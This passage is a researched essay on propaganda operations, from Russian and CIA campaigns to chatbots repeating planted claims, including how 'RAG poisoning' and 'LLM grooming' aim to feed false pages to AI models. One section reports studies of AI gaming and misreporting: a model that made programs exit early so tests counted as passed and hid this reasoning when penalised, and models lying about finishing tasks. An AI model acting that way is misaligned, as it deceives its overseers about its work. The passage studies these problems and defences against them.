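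Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, read the files in 2024 and wrote about them in "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", an article in *Foreign Affairs* (discussed on Lawfare by Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He argued that the campaign had achieved little with its intended audience and that its biggest boost came from anxious Western coverage. Pamment and Tsurtsumia reached a similar view in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, which drew on more than 3,000 of the documents. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

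The agency also reported bad news internally. In June 2024 a staff member told a meeting that political advertising in Germany had become impossible, though "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. According to the minutes, the cause was a Facebook ban on political advertisements. Bouchaud and colleagues knew of no such ban in those countries, so the staff may have misread Meta's filtering or preferred an explanation that did not blame anyone at the meeting.

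Officials in Moscow may also have wanted the publicity for its own sake. According to a message in a later leak, the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger "the image of a global Russian power" becomes. If this was the aim, Western headlines about Russian meddling were a real result, and counting them was a reasonable way to measure success. The files do not show how many officials thought this way.

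### Eighty-six million views

The later leak, which Delfi Estonia obtained in 2026, includes reports on individual hoaxes. One covers a fake video, imitating a report from the Saudi-based network Al Arabiya, that claimed Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) write in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* that, according to the file, the story reached over 86 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes the figure as an estimate of how many views the story *could* have reached, and RFE/RL could not verify it.

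The file's figure for the operation's own helpers, 19 "project contractors", is much lower, at more than 10 million views. The two posts for which RFE/RL gives public counts had about 2 million and 1.5 million views. The file's metadata dates it to 9 June 2025, five days after the video first appeared online, which was too soon to know whether it had changed anyone's opinion.

According to another file, a false story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in Marseille got over ten million views worldwide. Armenia has only about three million people, so many of those views probably came from elsewhere. Pashinyan won the June 2026 election decisively, according to *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). The story may still have lost him some votes, but the sponsor did not get the result it wanted.

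Plans for future work set the same kind of target. A German project had already created 200,000 web pages, according to a planning document that Baker and Bengani describe. Each month, it aimed to edit 100 articles and use them to "train" six AI platforms. The contractor could meet the editing target without attracting any readers, and the sponsor would struggle to check whether the articles had changed what a chatbot tells people.

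The Social Design Agency may not have written the reports on the hoaxes. Laine and colleagues note that many of the files have no clear author. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject attributes the reports on Zelensky and Pashinyan to Storm-1516, a separate Russian propaganda group, and observes that these reports emphasize debunks and how far they spread. If this attribution is right, the Social Design Agency is not the only group that treats a debunk as an achievement.

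When several teams serve the same officials, one may also take credit for another's work. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a folder that the agency prepared for the Presidential Administration, titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". It contained reposts and debunks of a story about a yacht supposedly bought for Zelensky. The story did reach a wide audience, because two American senators, Thom Tillis and JD Vance, repeated it. But it had appeared in English on DC Weekly, a website founded by John Mark Dougan, whom gnidaproject identifies as a key contractor for Storm-1516 at the time. The folder may therefore have credited one team with another's best result, although outsiders may have misjudged which team did which work.

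Lyndell judges that the operation has had more failures than successes overall. It still attracted Western attention. In November 2026 the European Union sanctioned 24 of the agency's employees, The Insider (2026) reported.

### Fictional partners and artificial views

False signs of success can also mislead outside investigators. In October 2024 OpenAI exposed "Stop News", an operation from Russia that ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI placed it in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have agreed "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to put their content on their supposed partners' sites without the administrators'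 knowledge.

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two. By then the operators had returned with AI-generated newsreaders and short videos, and OpenAI could compare their effort with the response:

| Channel | Public figures in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main X account | 172 followers; at most 4 retweets on any post |
| TikTok newsreader | About 1,900 followers; 5,855 likes across 56 videos |
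| YouTube newsreader | About 1,900 followers; some 255,000 views across 50 videos |

The YouTube videos had between 87 and 63,300 views each. OpenAI found no sign that people had re-shared them or that the media had cited them.

The operation looked like the work of a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to produce advertisements for businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites. Nobody has published the company's reports to its client, so it is unknown whether it presented the partnerships as real. A client who visited the British websites would have found the content there, as OpenAI did, but it took specialists to discover that the hosts had never agreed to carry it.

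BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Turkish firm that aimed a thousand fake accounts at Malaysia, had software that could create the activity it measured. The firm sold a platform that profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. It advertised the system as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic saw a request, made in support of the prime minister, for one million artificial views on his account.

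A dashboard that records those views would be accurate only in the sense that X would have counted them. It would not show the client how many Malaysians had seen the posts. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category Two, with no evidence that it had reached real communities. The firm was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, so it had a commercial reason to display large numbers. Anthropic did not establish whether any customer had relied on those numbers.

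### What studies have measured

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the best-known Russian campaign and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Theirs is the one large study that could connect what people saw with what they later thought. They surveyed 1,496 Americans several times during the 2016 election and linked their answers to their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, and people saw far more material from American politicians and news outlets than from these accounts.

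This is fairly strong evidence against large effects on ordinary Twitter users. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to see the posts, and a survey of that size could easily miss a shift of a point or less. The study also covered only Twitter, not Facebook posts or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

Generative AI has clearly increased how much such an operation can produce. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared articles that DC Weekly published before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site published more articles on a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site could therefore publish more without becoming less persuasive, but the experiment did not test whether the extra articles attracted more readers, because researchers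 gave participants the articles to read.

AI is much more persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers moved participants' attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more. In a separate test with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. But participants in such experiments have agreed to talk, and getting that agreement is the hardest part for a covert operator.

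Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that advantage. They built a working chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the voters had used the service normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot during that time, and people in one of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

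Before the main test, the team ran a smaller one in which it paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably. The table compares the results, with each shift measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Kind of persuasion | People in the analysis | Shift in attitude |
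|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income | 2,566 | 0.034 |
| A slanted chatbot on a topic that users were paid to discuss | 2,922 | 0.168 |
| One open argument about basic income | 1,406 | 0.36 |

Velez and colleagues also translated the first and last results into votes on a hypothetical proposal for $1,500 a month. The covert version moved support by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (margin −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved it by 21. The covert version did have a small effect on the more sensitive attitude scale, but it was barely detectable.

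The covert chatbot mostly failed because it lacked openings to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to users' news digests and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for each person reached, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A lack of openings therefore explains only part of the gap. The covert chatbot could raise the subject only in passing, at most once in a session, and users who encountered it did so in only a few conversations.

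The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks, so the open conversation's effect would likely decline similarly.

The chatbot in this experiment hid that it was trying to persuade, whereas a fake persona in an influence operation usually argues openly and hides who is paying. The MEK agent that impersonated an activist resembled the open conversation more than the covert one. An AI persona might therefore have a larger effect than the 1-point result on people willing to talk to it. Most operations have never found many such people, and nobody has published a measurement of how persuasive an operation was when it did.

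### Whether AI agents would report more honestly

An AI agent earns no fee, so it lacks a contractor's main reason to exaggerate. In some disclosed cases, a model gave its user unwelcome information. Anthropic reported, for example, that Claude's own research found nothing to corroborate allegations in the Turkish firm's dossiers.

A model can learn to overstate its work, because developers train it to score well and a convincing claim of success may score as well as actual success. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for writing code that passed automatic tests. The model learned to make programs quit before all the tests had run, which the system recorded as a pass. When the researchers also penalised the model for discussing such tricks in its written reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning its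 intention.

OpenAI found related behaviour in products already in use. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that reasoning models may learn during training to lie about having completed a task. In one test, when OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. In conversations chosen to represent normal ChatGPT use, OpenAI judged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's.

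These figures are for 2025 models and are a poor guide to the exact rate in later ones. The improvement shows that developers can reduce the problem. But even at 2.1 per cent, an agent that filed 50 progress reports a day would mislead its operator about once a day, and the operator might have no independent way to tell which report was wrong.

A sponsor could also receive an accurate report of a worthless result. If it told an agent to get a minister's posts a million views, the cheapest way would probably be to buy views or use fake accounts, and the agent could then truthfully report a million views.

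For now, a model's reports usually pass through people before they reach the sponsor. Operators who have a chatbot write their reports, as those behind "Dark Clark" did, still decide what the reports include. A firm that sells an automated campaign can likewise choose which of the agent's records to show its client.

Velez and colleagues had better information because they counted the chatbot's activity separately from its delivery of the message. The covert group held 92,308 sessions, a number that would look impressive on its own. The team also used a second AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether each mention of basic income fitted naturally into the conversation. A sponsor could order the same checks, but a contractor paid for activity would have little reason to propose them.

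## Propaganda that returns to the state that sent it

Besides misleading reports from its contractors, a sponsor can get its own false stories back as news, which is called replay. Usually, a proxy first places a story in a foreign newspaper or on a website. Other outlets repeat it and cite that newspaper or site, which hides the sponsor's role. A news agency or a well-known paper then carries the story, which leads readers to trust it. Finally, it reaches the sponsor's own public, its allies or the analysts who brief its leaders. The few officials who know the story is false cannot easily warn anyone without exposing the operation.

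The CIA saw its own propaganda reach the US press in September 1970, when it was trying to keep the socialist Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the first volume of the final report of the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry, quotes a CIA cable summary from that month. The summary reported "continued replay" of the agency's Chile material in seven Latin American cities, along with items in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and described all of this as good coverage.

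The cable does not show which American articles came from CIA material, and officers reporting on their own campaign had a reason to claim credit. The journalist Carl Bernstein made a stronger claim in *The CIA and the media* (1977), writing that false stories the CIA sent out on a wire service from Santiago "often turned up in American publications". He made the remark in passing and gave no count. CIA officials insisted that they did not try to influence American newspapers.

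### Books for foreigners that Americans read

By the end of 1967 the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books, about a quarter of them in English. Cultural organisations backed by the agency published many of them, usually without the author knowing who was paying. The books ranged from wildlife and safari titles to a Swahili translation of Machiavelli's *The Prince*.

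The English-language books were hard to keep away from Americans. The European branch of an American publisher released one about a student from a developing country who had studied in a communist country, and two major American magazines printed condensed versions. The CBS commentator Eric Sevareid, apparently unaware that the CIA was behind the book, wrote in a review that American propagandists might usefully hand it out to students abroad. At least once, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed a CIA book in *The New York Times*.

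According to CIA records from 1967, some books about China circulated mainly in the United States "as a prelude to later distribution abroad". E. Howard Hunt, who had managed the agency's contacts with American publishers, told the committee that Praeger was a commercial firm whose books "had to be seen, had to be reviewed". He doubted that much of Praeger's output had any impact abroad. The committee concluded that the CIA may have helped shape American attitudes to China at a time when independent information was scarce. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, because reviews and sales show that people saw the books but not what they came to believe.

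In 1967, after the press revealed that the CIA had been funding the National Student Association, Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the agency's covert work, banned the CIA from publishing in the United States. In the same order, he called "fallout" from foreign publications, the usual word for propaganda that drifted back, "inevitable and consequently permissible". Most of the CIA's later books were in foreign languages, which must have kept them from most American readers. But a former holder of FitzGerald's job testified that nobody could guarantee that the Associated Press would not pick up a hard-hitting news article planted overseas.

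### Whom the CIA warned

The CIA did protect some people from its own stories. It had separate rules for black propaganda, which appears to come from an unfriendly source. The covert branch was supposed to notify the agency's analysts or others in the intelligence community if such an operation might influence senior American officials or affect intelligence estimates. The CIA also coordinated regularly with the State Department's intelligence bureau. But the Church Committee pointed out that the notification procedure covered only black propaganda and only "senior U.S. officials", which left Congress and the public with no protection.

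The CIA owned two news services in Europe, and more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. The agency also warned a senior official at each of the major dailies that it controlled these services, but it did not tell their readers.

In the worst case, which reached Congress, the CIA gave $170,000 a year in 1974 and 1975 towards the publications of a Vietnamese institution it had inspired. The Vietnamese embassy in the United States sent the institution's magazine to every senator's and representative's office, and the institution invited a group of congressmen to Vietnam. According to CIA records, the agency had not meant to propagandise Americans, but it did so on one of the most disputed questions in American politics.

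The committee thought fallout was probably worst where people depended on a single contaminated source. Few major news organisations could cover events in remote places, so reports around the world reflected whatever propaganda was most common locally. Specialists in a region were also at risk, because they might rely heavily on material the CIA had paid for. Chatbots tested fifty years later showed the same weakness.

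### The story that America made AIDS

The Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for AIDS also reached the Soviet public, in this case deliberately. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland. Few people noticed. In October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the story and cited *Patriot*, so Soviet readers saw a story invented by the KGB presented as news from India.

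Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, then made the claim look scientific, and a pamphlet presenting his theory circulated at the 1986 summit of non-aligned countries in Harare. Newspapers in dozens of countries repeated the story. In March 1987 CBS reported the Soviet allegation on its evening news.

The campaign hurt Moscow when Soviet doctors were finding AIDS cases and Soviet officials wanted to work with American researchers. The Americans refused to cooperate on AIDS while the campaign continued, and Secretary of State George Shultz complained about it to Mikhail Gorbachev in October 1987. At the end of that month, two prominent Soviet scientists disowned the story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*.

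The Soviet press then largely dropped the subject, but Moscow could not stop others from repeating the story. Segal, who seems to have believed it, went on promoting it until his death in 1995. Historians still disagree about how far East German intelligence had directed him. Someone who thinks a government made the virus has less reason to trust official advice about it, but the wider damage is uncertain because similar rumours arose without Soviet help, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the Soviet campaign.

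### The campaign against China's vaccine

Fort Detrick came up again in 2020, when Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that COVID-19 might have started there. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) revealed that the American military responded with a covert campaign. Soldiers and contractors at a base in Tampa, Florida, ran fake accounts posing as Filipinos. Reuters found at least 300 on X, most of them created in the summer of 2020. Their posts disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which became the first available in the Philippines. One post in Tagalog told readers not to trust China because both the virus and the vaccine came from there.

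A parallel campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East played on the fear that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which would make them forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products.

At least six senior State Department officials responsible for Southeast Asia objected, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. One warned that relations with Manila were already "hanging from a thread". A senior officer told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." The Pentagon had previously needed embassy approval for such operations in peacetime, but a secret order that Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed in 2019 let commanders bypass the diplomats when their target was China or Russia. The contractors in Tampa were therefore following instructions from the Pentagon, which had chosen the message and removed the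 check that might have stopped it.

Facebook warned the Pentagon about the accounts in the summer of 2020, and the military promised to stop spreading COVID-related propaganda. The campaign continued until the Biden White House banned it in spring 2021.

Reuters could not determine how many people saw the propaganda or whether any died as a result. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. The low vaccination rate had other possible causes. Sinovac had arrived only in March, a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary, and China's conduct in the South China Sea gave them another reason to distrust the Chinese vaccine.

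Reuters found no evidence that the campaign targeted Americans, so this was not replay. Any harm fell on citizens of the Philippines, an American ally. The campaign may also have hurt American interests directly, since people who come to doubt one vaccine often doubt others, and American vaccines became widely available in the Philippines in early 2022.

The official response was modest. A senior Defense Department official acknowledged the propaganda, and a Pentagon spokeswoman pointed to China's disinformation about the origins of the virus. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) reported that the Philippine health department sought an investigation, and a Senate committee in Manila opened a hearing. The Pentagon's admission to the Philippine government became public only because Harry Roque, Duterte's former spokesman, described it on a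 podcast, according to Interaksyon's *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). In that document, which The Express Tribune quotes, the Pentagon conceded "some missteps in our Covid-related messaging", a mild description of a campaign that its planners had approved over the diplomats' objections. The Pentagon also called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities" and said that oversight had greatly improved since 2022.

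### How planted pages reach a chatbot

In all these cases, a story needed an editor, or at least a person with an account, to pass it on. A chatbot can now pass it on to each user who asks. Many chatbots search the web and write an answer from the pages they find, so someone can influence the answer by getting a page into the search results. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text. It works immediately and requires no access to the model. The slower route is through training, where the model learns from enormous amounts of web text collected by its developer.

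The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new European language model, recounts that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 websites, and that it published over 3.6 million articles that year. That is almost 10,000 a day. The network copies its articles from sources that include Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

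The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing aimed at AI models rather than people. John Mark Dougan, the founder of DC Weekly, told Russian officials at a conference in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His boast is good evidence of ambition, but it does not establish what the people running the Pravda network intended or whether the method works.

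The network's pages are also cited in places that people and chatbots rely on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A reader who traces a claim back to Wikipedia may well not check the source cited there.

### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

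The alarm about the network comes largely from *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. According to The Decoder, 48 per cent of answers debunked the story and 18 per cent were inconclusive.

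Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a far lower figure a few weeks later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim. Eight per cent, including some of the same answers, cited a Pravda site, and most of these either debunked the claim or warned that it was disputed. They criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, for using obscure ones and for including in its figure some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

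Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because of "data voids", subjects on which little reliable information exists, and not because of grooming. All 34 answers that cited the sites came from the ten narrowest questions, about details that mainstream news had not covered. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims.

The pattern is convincing, although 416 answers to 13 questions are much less informative than answers to 416 different questions would be. The conclusion is weaker, because a propagandist can exploit a data void, or create one by inventing an event that nobody else has any reason to cover. The finding is evidence against the idea that the network has changed what models say in general, but the easier strategy of being the only source on a small subject may still work.

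Later tests have produced rates from under 10 per cent to about 70 per cent, and much of the spread comes from the choice of questions. Euronews (2026) reports on a test by the British think tank Demos, which drew on articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the detailed results of the Demos test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes by far the largest test, which used software to write 6,000 questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

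| Test | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13, ten of them very narrow | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 50 claims from Prigozhin's fake rights group | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim; 31% used it without naming its origin |
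| NPR, 2026 | 30, on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Six chatbots | About 25% failed to debunk the story fully |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives |

The tests also count different things. GDI's 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28 per cent and the French model Mistral in 48 per cent, or roughly 20 and 34 per cent of all their answers. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral simply answered yes in one attempt and found no evidence of this in another.

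Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* argues that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because its samples were too small. It also criticises earlier researchers for choosing their questions in opaque ways. This explains more of the overstatement, because a small sample makes an estimate less certain without pushing it in either direction. In 2025 ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that results varied with the wording of the questions. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in just over 10 per cent of answers to its neutral questions and in almost a quarter of answers to questions designed to draw out pro-Russian views.

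The risk is therefore low for most people asking ordinary questions, and may be lower than with a search engine. NPR found that chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, though the AI summaries above those results did worse. The risk is much higher for someone who asks about an obscure event in a place with few reporters. Much of an intelligence analyst's work involves such questions, and the Church Committee worried about these same specialists.

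Governments are buying these tools. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that American federal agencies are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on language models, and AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points to public registers of official AI tools in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. A chatbot could plausibly repeat a state's propaganda to that state's own officials, but there is no documented case, and none of the tests above traced a planted story back to an official of the state that had planted it.

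### What models absorb in training

A chatbot that finds a planted page by searching can link to it, but a model that absorbed the page's claim in training usually cannot identify its source. Discussing a study of Chinese state media, a researcher quoted by Princeton SPIA (2026) said that large language models "separate the message from the messenger".

For that study, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They found more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched state-scripted news or articles from a Communist Party app. These made up 1.64 per cent of the total, and a much larger share of documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions. When the team trained an open-weight model further on scripted news, its answers became more favourable to the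 government. Commercial models seem to have been trained on similar material, since they could reproduce distinctive phrases from it.

The effect was clearest in the state's own language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, nine human judges compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Censorship may explain part of the gap, because it leaves models less Chinese-language criticism of the state to learn from.

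This was open propaganda for a domestic audience, so the study provides little evidence on whether a covert campaign of planted pages could have the same effect. If one could, the study suggests that people who use chatbots in the state's own language would be most exposed, including its officials. A Chinese official who asks a chatbot in Chinese how people regard the leadership will tend to get a more flattering answer than a foreigner who asks in English.

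### What automation changes

Language used to help keep propaganda written for foreigners from reaching readers at home. After 1967 the CIA could publish a book in Swahili and expect few Americans to read it. A chatbot can use a page in one language to answer a question in another, so a story written for one small country can reach the sponsor's capital without a translator or a foreign correspondent. Chatbots can also find corrections in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in checking online information, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English.

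The volume of an automated campaign also makes it harder to warn a state's own analysts about false stories. The CIA's warning system depended on covert officers knowing which stories were theirs and which parts were false. An automated campaign may log everything it publishes, but the log does not show which claims the model made up. Some of these will be details that nobody ordered, like the slightly inflated death toll in El and Zou's experiment. An officer would have to check every article before warning the analysts.

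AI-written stories can also become sources for other AI systems. In 2024 NewsGuard found chatbots treating Russian disinformation sites as genuine local newspapers, and described a cycle in which AI systems generate, repeat and validate the same falsehoods. When two chatbots agree, they may both be drawing on the same planted article. An article on Lawfare describes how chatbots can pick up such stories even when nobody planned to influence AI, once enough fringe sites have repeated a story for it to appear in ordinary search results.

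The basic conditions for replay have changed little since 1970. A story still spreads furthest where there is little independent reporting, and it still needs a source that people trust. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checks in a model's training data may improve its answers considerably.

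Developers can also leave known propaganda sites out of training data. The *TildeOpen LLM* team removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and believed it was the first to filter out state propaganda in this way. A sponsor could in principle protect its own officials by giving their chatbot's maker a list of the pages it had planted, much as the CIA once warned its analysts. If the list leaked, it would reveal that the sponsor had planted those pages, and it might not help much anyway. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 in 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Thirty-four answers are too few to settle the matter, but blocking a list of sites cannot remove a claim that has already spread to other sites.

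## Deniability, exposure and legal responsibility

The CIA could warn only a few people about the stories it planted, because American policy required the government to be able to disown them. The National Security Council set that requirement in June 1948 in directive NSC 10/2, which the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* quotes. Planners had to hide American responsibility from outsiders and ensure that, if an operation was discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The directive listed propaganda first among covert activities, ahead of economic warfare and sabotage.

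The council therefore expected some operations to come to light, but it did not specify who had to find the denial plausible, or for how long. In practice, the government could deny that the United States was involved, or it could admit that some agency was responsible and deny that the president had known. Congress largely removed the second option in 1974 by requiring the president to approve each CIA covert action personally.

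### Denials that nobody believes

Many governments have kept denying operations after almost everyone knew who was behind them. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that such denials often serve a purpose. They distinguish between whether people can see a sponsor's role and whether the sponsor acknowledges it. British officials made the same distinction in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's part in it, and "deniable" if there was some evidence against Britain but ministers could still get away with a denial in Parliament or at the United Nations.

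A denial that nobody believes can still help a state. The state can threaten an opponent without forcing it to respond in public. When Britain ran a secret war against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser knew so much about it that he sent the people in charge a Christmas card. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that MI6 was arming the Afghan resistance, because a denial would have taken some pressure off Moscow. Doubt about who is responsible can also slow an alliance that has to agree before it acts. And a state can gain a reputation for being able to act anywhere. The KGB counted a forgery as useful even after the Americans had exposed it, because it might remind a foreign leader of things the CIA really had done.

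This argument works better for arms than for propaganda. A rifle fires equally well when its target knows who supplied it, but an article by an invented local journalist depends on readers not knowing who paid for it. If people don't believe a propaganda sponsor's denial, the sponsor gains mainly when it wants to look powerful, as some of the Social Design Agency's clients may have wanted to. If it wants to persuade people, it loses most of what it paid for.

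Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Cormac and Aldrich mention that President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But Kennedy had publicly accepted responsibility, so the rise is little evidence of the value of denial. Historians also cannot count the operations that stayed secret, as Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge, so they cannot tell how often a believable denial succeeds.

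Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, argues instead that leaders turn to covert action because the people who keep them in power believe in a threat and want something done about it. On this account, exposure does little harm at home if the operation fits what those people already believe.

Cormac and Aldrich see a drawback to implausible denial. A state with a reputation for lying about its operations gets blamed for things it did not do. During the insurgency in Iraq, rumours spread that the CIA was flying in Saudi suicide bombers to punish Iraqis. Such rumours are hard to answer because an honest denial sounds like the earlier dishonest ones.

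### The CIA's foundations and *Ramparts* magazine

From the early 1950s the CIA secretly paid American student, labour and cultural groups to compete abroad with groups that communist governments financed. It passed the money through charitable foundations, some genuine and some existing only on paper, so that each group could name a respectable donor. The CIA's secret history of the affair, by its staff historian Michael Warner, concludes that the groups' funding had to be both plausible and secret, and that these requirements were "mutually contradictory". American foundations filed public tax returns, so a donor that looked real also left records that a curious outsider could follow.

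Officials saw the danger years in advance. In 1961 a senior State Department official feared a "cultural U-2 incident", referring to the American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down the year before. The CIA's lawyers began warning of the danger in 1962, but the office that ran the funding network told them they were exaggerating.

In August 1964 Wright Patman, a congressman who was investigating tax-exempt foundations, asked the CIA about its links with one of them, the J. M. Kaplan Fund. The agency promised more information but never supplied it. Patman then announced in an open session that the fund had carried CIA money, and named eight other bodies that had paid into it. The agency stopped using the eight, but several genuine foundations had already listed them as donors on public tax forms. By October 1966 an internal study had found that each grant could be traced to every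 other, but the CIA still did not tell Congress that its network might collapse.

*Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine, got its tip from a former employee of the National Student Association and checked it against these records. They showed, for instance, that in 1964 a family foundation gave the association $6,000 and received $6,000 from one of Patman's eight. When the story broke in February 1967, the government admitted funding the association. Other reporters now had a confirmed case to work from, and in less than a week they exposed dozens of other organisations.

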